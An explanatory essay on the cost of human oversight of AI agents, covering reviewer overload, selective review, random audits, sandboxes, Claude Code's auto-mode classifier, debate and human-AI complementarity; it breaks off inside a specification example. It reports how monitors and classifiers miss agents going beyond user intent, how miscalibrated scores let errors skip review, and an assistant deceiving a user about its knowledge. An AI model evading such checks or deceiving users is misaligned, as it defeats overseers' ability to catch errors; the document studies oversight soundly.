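In Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 the agents employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research teams the ratio was 19 to one, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). Even employees outside the technical teams would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

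The employees responded by building tools that show what the agents are doing and by monitoring their progress, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". The share of meta-work rose from 10% to 22%. Because their attention was scarce, people at Anthropic spent more of their time on supervision, although they still couldn't read everything. Anthropic sells these agents and its employees know them unusually well, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary employer would do.

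According to the Korean summary, waiting for human input takes up about 80% of interactive session time. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) makes the weaker claim that 80% of session delays come from waiting for people. If the summary is right, removing the wait would make the average session five times faster, by the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law.

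A faster session may not benefit anyone. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that Wilmers and colleagues do not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs very little unless somebody needs its results, so a company that treats all waiting as waste will overestimate what it gains by removing people.

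The share of junior staff among Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, which is the "missing junior loop" that Catalini, Hui and Wu warned about.

### The software firm with a target

The best evidence on why a company reduced human review comes from the firm that He and colleagues studied. The firm kept its reviewers, who looked at roughly 2.4 times as many changes as in early 2025 and commented on about 1.7 times as many. They still reviewed a smaller share of pull requests, because the agents' work grew faster than theirs.

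Experienced reviewers were harder for the firm to obtain than computing power, which is a more convincing explanation than lack of money. The firm put no limit on developers' use of AI tools, and its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. In the final month, it spent about $19 per pull request, which is about what a 20-minute review at $60 an hour would have cost.

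Greater trust in AI-written code also doesn't seem to be why the firm dropped human review. He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month and found that those labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as the others to receive a human review. Coverage fell for both groups, as one would expect if reviewers were overloaded. Late in the study, however, the firm began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, which suggests that its trust in automated checking was growing.

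Individual reviewers' records also suggest overload. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It seems that each reviewer had a fairly fixed capacity for careful reading and read the extra changes less carefully. Someone who saw only the silent approvals might conclude that the reviewers had become careless.

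### Agents that still depend on people

Many organisations have kept people involved. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and carried out 20 detailed case studies. They found that 74% of deployed agents depended mainly on human evaluation and 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. "Evaluation" here means judging whether the agent's work is good enough, which is broader than approving each action.

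These organisations paid for people because they couldn't yet rely on the agents; reliability was the practitioners' biggest difficulty. This fits the break-even rule and suggests that the 74% will fall as agents improve, whatever happens to the price of review. The survey predates the models of 2026, so the figure may already be falling.

Humans may be removed more slowly outside software. Nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's data come from software engineering. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls that field something of an exception, because programs can check the results and errors surface quickly. In law, by contrast, only a qualified practitioner can verify the work. A law firm might therefore keep its human reviewers long after a software company has removed most of its own.

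### Brandwine's argument from inconsistency

Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, thinks people are the wrong safeguard for reasons that have little to do with price. In an interview reported in *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026), he said that "humans are not terribly consistent". *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes his argument that people asked to approve an agent's actions repeatedly will do a good job, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one.

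Brandwine compares these reviewers to emergency room staff, who run to every alarm on the first day but stop responding after enough false alarms, and eventually a patient comes to harm. Sociologists call this normalisation of deviance, in which people skip a procedure, nothing bad happens, and skipping it becomes normal. Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity and narrow permissions, the logs record which employee it acted for, and that employee answers for the result even if nobody approved the individual steps.

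Brandwine is probably right about repetitive approval, but cost still matters because organisations can pay for enough staff to keep reviewers attentive. European rules normally limit airport security staff to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, followed by at least ten minutes on something else. Keeping a screen staffed on this schedule takes 50% more people. An organisation that asks one person to approve agents' actions all day saves on staff, and some of the resulting inconsistency comes from that saving. Brandwine's argument also involves speed, since The Executive Brief's *Amazon Security’s Eric Brandwine says humans in the loop fail* describes his objection as one about people working at high velocity.

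Accountability is also different from oversight. An employee who answers for an outage afterwards has a reason to set up the agent carefully, but may have had no chance to prevent the error. As Hembree notes, Amazon also has a commercial interest here. It sells the computing services on which customers run their agents, and would sell more if the agents didn't wait for people.

Amazon has also added human oversight. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, it introduced reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after incidents in which it lost orders and revenue. In one of them, an agent drew bad advice from an outdated internal wiki. The engineers were no more consistent than before, but Amazon's estimate of the loss from an unreviewed mistake had changed.

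Machines aren't reliably attentive either. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents miss such evidence overall. Knowing whether an agent would do better than a tired reviewer requires measuring both.

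### How much cheaper review could have prevented

Delay and a shortage of skilled attention explain more of these removals than reviewers' pay does, which does not clearly explain any of them.

| Case | Best explanation | What cheaper review could have preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Stock trading | Speed, with help from the law | Almost nothing at the level of single trades |
| Chess | Judgement | Nothing |
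| Military targeting | Tempo, and tolerance of error | Some checking, if commanders had used the time saved for it |
| Flight engineers | Automation of the job, with the law's permission | Very little |
| Second pilots | Still present, because the law requires them | Not applicable |
| Permission prompts for coding agents | Delay and inattention | Some, mostly through fewer and better questions |
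| Review at the software firm | Too few reviewers for the work | Perhaps most of the lost coverage |

Only the software firm's figures allow an estimate. Each reviewer there had about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025. If reviewers had spent the same total time on review, tools that halved the time per change would have let them keep the original 89% coverage. But the median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. If review time depends on length, reviewers would have had to read each line about 3.6 times as fast. That target is demanding but not absurd, because reviewing involves much besides reading, such as working out what a change is for.

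The firm would also have had to use the time saved to review a larger share of changes. Its managers had a target to meet and might have used the faster reviewers to merge even more changes instead. The relief would have lasted only until the number of changes per reviewer doubled again.

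## Reducing the number of decisions a person must review

An organisation that can't find enough reviewers can have them review fewer changes. This can save far more than making each review faster. A tool that halves the time per review halves the cost of review, while sending only one change in ten to a person cuts it by 90%. The hard part is choosing which changes to send and limiting the damage from errors in the rest.

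### Selective review

In selective review, software estimates the chance that each decision is wrong and the loss if it is. It multiplies the two to get the expected loss, and passes the decision to a person if that exceeds a threshold set by the break-even rule. If a review costs $30 and catches 60% of serious errors, it benefits society once the expected loss exceeds $50. A change to log-in code that could cause a $100,000 loss therefore needs review even if the chance of an error is only 0.1%. A change to a help page that could do at most $40 of damage never needs review.

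Suppose that the software company's 1,000 changes that day contain ten serious errors, and that each error causes $10,000 in losses. Six of the errors are in the 100 changes with the highest scores, two are in the next 100, one is in the next 300 and one is in the last 500. The company still bears 20% of the losses.

| Changes reviewed | Cost of review | Errors caught | Loss from missed errors | Total cost to society | Total cost to the company |
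|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| 100 | $3,000 | 3.6 | $64,000 | $67,000 | $15,800 |
| 200 | $6,000 | 4.8 | $52,000 | $58,000 | $16,400 |
| 500 | $15,000 | 5.4 | $46,000 | $61,000 | $24,200 |
| 1,000 | $30,000 | 6.0 | $40,000 | $70,000 | $38,000 |

The company dropped the $30 review altogether when it had no scores, but with scores it keeps 100 reviews a day. These catch more than half of the errors that full review would catch, at a tenth of the cost, although 200 reviews a day would be better for society.

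Selective review can make expensive reviews worthwhile, but it can also reduce oversight when reviews are already cheap. At $9 each, the company reviewed all 1,000 changes, because a review saved it $12 on average. Scores show the company that reviewing the 800 safest changes saves it at most $4 each, so it drops those reviews, although each was worth between $12 and $20 to society. It then catches 4.8 errors a day instead of 6.

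All of this depends on how accurate the scores are. They are well calibrated if, for example, about 2% of the changes given a 2% chance of error contain one. Suppose that the agent understates every risk fivefold and that the company, to serve society, reviews everything scored above 0.5%. The second hundred changes have a true error rate of 2% but score 0.4%, so nobody reviews them and 1.2 fewer errors are caught a day. Because the scores still rank the changes correctly, the company can easily fix this by comparing scores with outcomes and lowering the threshold to 0.1%. Changing the threshold doesn't help if the ranking is wrong. If the scores are no better than chance, reviewing 200 changes catches 1.2 errors instead of 4.8.

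The simplest way to score an agent's uncertainty is to ask how confident it is. *Functional Entropy* (2026) describes another method for code, in which a model writes several answers to the same request and an AI judge groups those that behave alike. Many small groups indicate high uncertainty. If the judge wrongly separates equivalent programs, the score is too high, which wastes a reviewer's time but doesn't cause errors to skip review. A model that makes the same mistake every time is more dangerous, because its answers agree and the score is low.

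An agent can also use its user's past approvals to decide how often to ask, as the coding agent in *Hedwig* (2026) does. With a simulated user who approved 95% of requests, it began skipping the check on its plan for low-risk work, though signs of serious risk, such as a security-sensitive file, still triggered one. This is sensible if the user read the requests, but reflexive approvals would also lead the agent to ask less, without showing that it needs less oversight.

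### Two agents with almost the same accuracy

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much review different agents need to reach the same standard. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. A typical audit asks whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system searches the patient's record, gives a verdict and states its confidence as a percentage. A verdict at or above the threshold stands, and a clinician reviews the rest. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

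(share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate)

For example, if clinicians review 30% of cases and get 90% of those right, and the system gets 77% of the rest right, overall accuracy is about 81%.

Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, to rule out thresholds that had done well only by chance. A system qualified at a target of 76% only if its reliability was very probably above 76%, so they looked for thresholds that gave at least 81% on the first half. By itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. But to qualify, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Over 10,000 audits, a hospital that chose GPT-5.4 for its slightly higher accuracy would need 960 more reviews.

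The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much review the confidence scores saved. If the hospital picked cases for review at random, it would have to review about 48% of them to reach 81% with either system. Sonnet 5's scores reduced that by perhaps 19 percentage points, and GPT-5.4's by about nine. Some systems' scores were too coarse to allow much choice of threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, used only five different confidence levels.

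No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% right, and they acknowledge that the real rate may depend on the threshold, because selective review sends people the hard cases. If reviewers got only 80% right, reliability would fall by about three points with Sonnet 5 and four with GPT-5.4. The 90% assumption looks optimistic beside *From Days to Minutes* (2026), in which six clinicians triaged data from patients monitored at home. When they regraded 20 of their own cases, they gave the same answer 75.8% of the time on average, and one did so only 55% of the time. Consistency isn't the same as accuracy, and triage is a different task, but a reviewer who changes their answer on a case can't have been right both times. The comparison between the two systems is more secure than the 76% figure.

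### An agent that chooses when to ask

An organisation could train the agent to decide when it needs a person, instead of applying a fixed threshold. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a two-player game. At each step the agent either acts alone or asks, and at the same moment the person either trusts it or checks. If the agent asks and the person checks, the person can replace the agent's proposed action or shut the agent down. Otherwise the action goes ahead.

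The agent and the person receive the same reward, which falls a lot if the agent does something unsafe and a little whenever the agent asks or the person checks. In one experiment, the penalties were 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and checking. If a check always prevents the harm, asking is worthwhile once the chance of harm exceeds the combined penalty of 0.2 divided by 50, or 0.4%. The players are in effect learning a threshold for when to review an action.

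Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, when an agent gains by acting alone instead of asking, the person is no worse off. This is almost true by definition when the two share a reward. They also show that if the agent's and the person's rewards differ slightly, the person's possible loss is at most proportional to the difference. The conditions matter more than the proof, because someone has to build an agent that counts the person's losses as its own and specify in advance which actions are unsafe.

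The tests used tasks with vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock without saying which guests. After training, the agent asked the human at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones. A second language model played the human, so the result is weak evidence of how people would behave.

Even with these excellent rates, most of the agent's questions would be unnecessary where danger is rare. If ten of the software company's 1,000 changes were risky, the agent would ask about all ten and about 39 safe ones. Still, two or three reviewers could handle 49 questions a day at 20 minutes per question.

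The person in this game can't intervene unless the agent asks, a rule Overman and Bayati chose to represent settings where forced intervention is too expensive. Under this rule, nobody reviews a risk that the agent doesn't recognise. A change with a misleadingly low score also goes unreviewed. Finding these errors requires checking work that nobody had reason to suspect.

### Random auditing

In random auditing, a reviewer examines a fixed share of decisions chosen by chance. Suppose that the share is 2% and that an agent keeps making the same mistake. The chance that the audit passes over one occurrence is 0.98. The chance that it passes over all of 100 occurrences is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 0.13, so the audit includes at least one of them with a probability of 87%. In general, for a sampling rate *r* and a fault that occurs *n* times,

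chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

A reviewer may look at a faulty change and miss the fault. If reviewers recognise it 60% of the time, the effective rate is 1.2% rather than 2%.

| Times the fault occurs | Chance that a 2% audit includes it | Chance that a reviewer also recognises it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 11% |
| 50 | 64% | 45% |
| 100 | 87% | 70% |
| 150 | 95% | 84% |

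At an audit rate of *r*, a fault must occur about 3 ÷ *r* times for the audits to have a 95% chance of including it, or 150 times at a rate of 2%. The total number of decisions doesn't matter. To catch a fault that occurs 150 times, a company with a million changes a day needs no higher rate than one with a thousand, though it pays for more audits.

At the software company, a 2% audit means 20 reviews a day, which cost only $600 at $30 each. But a fault occurs an average of 50 times before the audit first includes it, and 83 times before a reviewer recognises it. By the time the company can fix the cause, it has lost about $4,000 if each occurrence costs $50, or $830,000 if each costs $10,000. Random auditing therefore suits frequent, minor faults but is nearly useless against a single disaster, as Kretschmer and colleagues objected when they discussed the EU's rules.

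The formula also assumes that each occurrence of a mistake is in a separate decision. If an agent makes the same mistake 100 times within one pull request, the audit has a 2% chance of including that pull request.

Audits are most useful alongside selective review, because they sample the decisions that were scored as safe. The software company could review its 100 riskiest changes and 2% of the other 900, or 118 changes a day. The 900 contain four serious errors, and auditors would find one about every 21 working days. If they found one every week, the company would know that its scores were missing more serious errors than expected. This evidence accumulates slowly, though, and becomes less relevant when the agent is updated.

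### Limited permissions and reversible actions

A person doesn't need to approve an action that can do no harm, or one that they can easily undo. An organisation can therefore reduce review by blocking the agent's access to everything except the files, tools and websites that the task requires. The agent works freely within those limits and needs a person's approval only to go beyond them. The system also keeps copies of earlier states, so that someone can inspect the finished work and reverse it if necessary.

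A sandbox is an environment that enforces such limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the one in Claude Code. The agent can change files in its working folder but not outside it, and can connect only to approved servers. Both restrictions are necessary because an agent with free network access could send away any secrets it can read, and one that could alter system files could remove the network restriction. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. This did not require an AI to judge which actions were safe.

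Someone still has to decide which actions agents can take without review. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a written specification for each application that states what its agents may do and marks the points where a run must pause for a person. One careful decision about the specification then replaces thousands of small ones, but a mistake in that decision can be repeated thousands of times.

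When an agent's actions can be undone, a person can review them later instead of making the agent wait for approval. If the software company's agent works on a copy, it can finish a series of dependent changes without stopping, and a reviewer can check the combined result before it goes live. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a file system called YoloFS that works this way, and another system, GoEx, that lets actions take effect and relies on a person to check and undo them afterwards. The review itself still takes time.

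Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs a command before anyone approves it and can then undo the effects. The same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another. For instance, a command to clear out old build files runs whatever the project's script contains, and that script may delete the source code. Caper saves a snapshot, runs the command with the network switched off, and records which files changed and what the command tried to send. An AI approver compares these effects with the user's request, and Caper either keeps the result or restores the snapshot. On a test with harmful behaviour hidden inside ordinary tools, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Seeing what a command did seems to be much more useful to an approver than reading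 the command closely, and human approvers could use the same evidence.

Restoring a snapshot can't undo a sent email or a payment. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. The errors also tended to occur early, typically about a fifth of the way through a run, so someone who reviews only the end may have to throw away most of the work. These results suggest that even a brief human check of the plan is valuable.

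### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Anthropic has gone further and handed most of the remaining approvals to AI. *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a feature that lets Claude make permission decisions on the user's behalf. By November 2026, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's competitor Cursor has made a similar change, which Gomes and McPeak also justify by citing approval fatigue.

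Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a coding agent can act without asking the user to approve each step. The agent can read and search files without approval. It can also edit files inside the project, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits later. An AI classifier judges everything else, such as commands and web requests. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. A quick check flags anything doubtful, and a slower one reconsiders only the flagged actions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

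On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because that sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

Anthropic then compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both the testers and the classifier would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer, which probably made them less careful.

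Anthropic's figures from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have given their agents different work from those who chose auto mode.

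This removes the human from decisions about individual commands. Nobody approves a command before it runs, and a person who learns later that it deleted a production database can't reverse it. But most of the approvals it replaced were probably nominal, so little meaningful oversight was lost. Anthropic acknowledges that developers who did read each command have more to lose, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

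Whether the developer still oversees the task as a whole depends on how they use the time they save. They can approve the plan, interrupt the agent and examine the finished work. If they do, they provide on-the-loop oversight with less effort, but the product doesn't require any of these steps.

Auto mode also shifts some of the oversight work to the people who review pull requests. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests. If reviewers had been reading every pull request and had no spare time, they could now read only 80% of them. Reviewers at the firm that He and colleagues studied were already covering a smaller share of pull requests for this reason. A company that removes approvals during the work may therefore need to choose which finished work to review.

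### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening in Sweden provides the fullest evidence that people can catch more while reviewing less. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a randomised trial that assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022.

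In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. This rate is a good measure of what the readers missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate with AI was 12% lower, but the difference was between about 82 cases and 93, and could be due to chance. The trial showed that AI-supported screening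 was not appreciably worse, which is what it was designed to test.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The improvement in detection was statistically significant and, according to epocrates, held across age groups and levels of breast density. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* summarises earlier results from the same trial, in which radiologists did 44% less reading. Since everyone in the standard group had two readings, a 44% reduction implies that only about 12% of women in the AI group had a second one.

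The hospitals could remove almost half of the readings and still have a radiologist look at every mammogram because the old system used two readers for each one. If the AI gave a cancer a low score, the remaining radiologist might still find it. The software company has at most one reviewer per change, so the same cut would leave many changes with none, and a coding error with a low score would go straight to customers.

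Mammograms are also more uniform than most office work. Radiologists ask the same question about each one, and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers they missed, so developers could train and test the software's scores against known outcomes. A company whose agents do something different every month has no comparable record, and a threshold that worked last month may fail on the new work.

The trial can't separate the effect of choosing which mammograms to read twice from the effect of helping radiologists read each one. The help may explain more of the improvement in detection, since removing a second reader doesn't by itself find any cancers. The clinics also didn't have to match a rival that used no radiologists, so they could keep the time they saved or use it on the women with the highest scores.

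## Making each human review faster

Help like the Swedish radiologists had in reading each mammogram can make a human judgement cheaper without removing it. It may reduce the time a reviewer spends, the skill the reviewer needs or the wait for an answer. Skill matters because experts are scarce, and Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists reliance on specialists among the reasons oversight may become more expensive.

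Shlegeris thinks the main purpose of such help is to save reviewers' time, and the software company needs only a modest saving. At $60 an hour, a tool that cut each review from 20 minutes to under 12 would bring the cost of a review below the $12 it is worth to the company, as long as the tool was cheap and reviewers still caught 60% of serious errors.

### Critiques

A critique is one model's list of possible faults in another model's work. At the software company, the critic model would receive the change, the request behind it and the surrounding code. One fault on its list might be that line 40 deletes a customer's record before line 52 copies it. The reviewer would read those two lines, perhaps run a test, and accept or dismiss the claim. Confirming a fault at a known place usually takes much less time than finding it.

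If the critic reports nothing, however, the reviewer still knows little about the faults it may have missed. A reviewer who checks only the listed faults relies on the critic to have found them all, but reading the rest of the code as well may save no time. Suppose each claim takes two minutes to check and the reviewer spends five more minutes skimming the remaining code. With three claims, the review takes 11 minutes, just inside the company's limit. With eight, it takes 21 minutes, longer than it did without the critic.

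Experiments on code review suggest that AI assistance doesn't always save reviewers time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which an AI wrote patches in response to reviewers' comments. Reviewers who could see the patches spent 5.5% longer on each change, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the patches too. The slowdown disappeared when the tool showed the patches in full only to the code's authors and collapsed them for reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. They found additional minor faults but no additional severe ones, and saved no time.

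Scientists who took part in a trial at AAAI, a large AI conference, had similar complaints. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), they preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, but thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues. About half agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught.

*ExCritique* (2026) describes a visual tool for inspecting AI-written explanations together with automatic scores of their quality. In a short timed task, people found more faulty explanations with it than with a simpler tool. It therefore saved time, although the task was much narrower than reviewing code.

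Model critiques may help more if they come before human review. An agent can receive a critique within seconds and correct its change, which spares the reviewer a round of comments and the author a wait. This mostly reduces delay, and the reviewer still has to look for problems that both models missed.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They imagined a person judging a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the person has never studied. One debater, Alice, claims the proof is wrong and names a lemma on page 1729 as the first mistake. Bob defends the lemma, and the two narrow their disagreement to a single inference simple enough for the judge to check. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a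 lie, because a dishonest debater has to defend every step and an honest opponent needs to find only one flaw.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge would have to read. Suppose the disputed answer comes from a computation with about a million simple steps, each combining two earlier values into a new one.

1. Alice writes down the result of every step.
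2. Bob either accepts them all or points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads Bob's pointer. Twenty bits are enough to identify one step in a million, because 2 multiplied by itself 20 times is about a million.
4. The judge reads Alice's result for that step and its two inputs, which takes three more bits, and checks whether the result follows.

The judge has read 23 bits out of a million. In general, a computation with *s* steps requires at most

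log₂(*s*) + 3

bits, so doubling its length adds only one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for every problem that a debate can efficiently settle: the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

This is a striking result, but it is measured in bits rather than in minutes of a reviewer's time. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability and that the judge never gets the last step wrong. Most arguments about a business plan or a medical diagnosis also have no agreed list of steps. Even when there is one, an honest debater may know that a conclusion is false without being able to locate the mistake. Irving, Christiano and Amodei also worried that people might lose track of a long debate even if they could check each step by itself.

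Researchers have tested shorter debates on people. In an early experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debates between humans needed fewer rounds than the other arrangements, including a single adviser. More recent experiments used AI debaters. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. Each person judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds with AI systems that could cite sources. In some sessions two systems debated, and in others a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time.

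*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 507 people and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The debates covered scientific and technical subjects that few people know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge could read the whole debate in about three minutes.

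| Correct answers | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology (2026) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, while a single adviser did not. The gain in the newer study looks larger than it is because the judges started below chance. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the subject, which helps explain the low starting accuracy. After the debate, the judges were only about eight percentage points above chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3% but multiplied the human time per question.

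Debate reduces the skill a reviewer needs, since these judges were not experts, but it has not yet been shown to save time. A session on one COVID-19 claim took about 11 minutes, and a code change may depend on dozens of claims. A company that cared only about accuracy might also prefer an AI judge. Carro and colleagues found that most weaker AI judges gained little from debate, but one of them, GPT-5.2, answered 84.9% of the questions correctly without it.

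### Human-AI complementarity

Human-AI complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. This is possible only if they make different mistakes and someone can tell whose answer to use. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind achieved it on a realistic task, deciding whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were factually accurate.

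Jain and colleagues had 1,918 sentences with trusted answers. An AI that searched the web judged 87.7% of them correctly, while individual people averaged 75.1% and their majority votes reached 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority votes were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. When the researchers used the majority votes for those sentences and the AI's answers for the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3%.

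They then tested different kinds of help on the difficult sentences. Some people saw the AI's search results and quotations from web pages. Others also saw its reasoning, verdict or confidence. People who saw the reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right, but worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Showing only the search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, and did not lower it when the AI was wrong. The whole system reached 91.3% accuracy with majority votes from people who had this help.

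A short debate between two versions of the AI did not help, which seems to conflict with the debate experiments. This may be because these people could look things up themselves. Evidence they can check is probably more useful to them than an argument about it, while people who can't check have little but the arguments to rely on.

Reaching 91.3% took about 20 minutes of human time per sentence, because people rated about 15 sentences an hour and each sentence needed around five ratings for a majority vote. The benefit also faded. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who had more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. So this kind of help lowers the skill a novice needs, but a company may have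 to withdraw it as its reviewers improve.

Later studies have found complementarity harder to achieve on other tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, combined people's answers with those of GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long documents and deception. The combination was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. They also divided questions into smaller ones and asked people to answer those the AI was unsure about. This helped with facts and long documents but not with detecting deception. The smaller questions tended to cover what a conversation was about, and nobody was asked whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

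*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with a study of 416 people and 3,957 questions, such as whether a household robot's plan was safe. One group saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, with reasons. Another worked through smaller questions prepared by Gemini, which had already filled in most of the answers. Three people voted on each question.

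| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 37% | 62.5% |
| People with Sonnet's three answers | 84% | 21% | 61.7% |
| People alone, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36% | 62.5% |
| People with Gemini's smaller questions | 89% | 22% | 64.5% |

The overall figures barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes, and correcting mistakes is the main reason to have a reviewer. Shi and colleagues did not show that they assigned people to the groups at random, so some of the difference may have other causes, but it is too large and too consistent across the two methods to dismiss.

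One case shows that a faster review can be less accurate, which measuring speed alone would miss. An assistant gave an answer about eating disorders that assumed the user was male, then claimed to have no information about the user's gender. All three people who reviewed this unaided recognised the deception, taking 22 to 50 seconds. Two of the three who saw Sonnet's suggested answers missed it, and the two reliable timings for that group were 9 and 28 seconds.

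### Specifications and machine-checked proofs

A reviewer doesn't have to read the AI's work if a program can verify that the work is correct. The reviewer instead reads a specification, an exact statement of what the result must satisfy. The AI produces the result and a formal proof that it meets the specification, and a proof checker checks every step of the proof, so the reviewer has to trust the checker but not the AI.

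Suppose that the software company's agent writes a new routine for sorting lists of numbers. The routine is 900 lines long because it uses different methods for short, long and nearly sorted lists. A reviewer who can study 300 lines an hour needs three hours, which costs $180. The specification has ten lines:

```
input:  a list A of whole numbers
output: a list B of whole numbers
for every list A:
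    the routine finishes
    A itself stays unchanged
    for every position i in B before the last:
        B[i] is not larger than B[i + 1]
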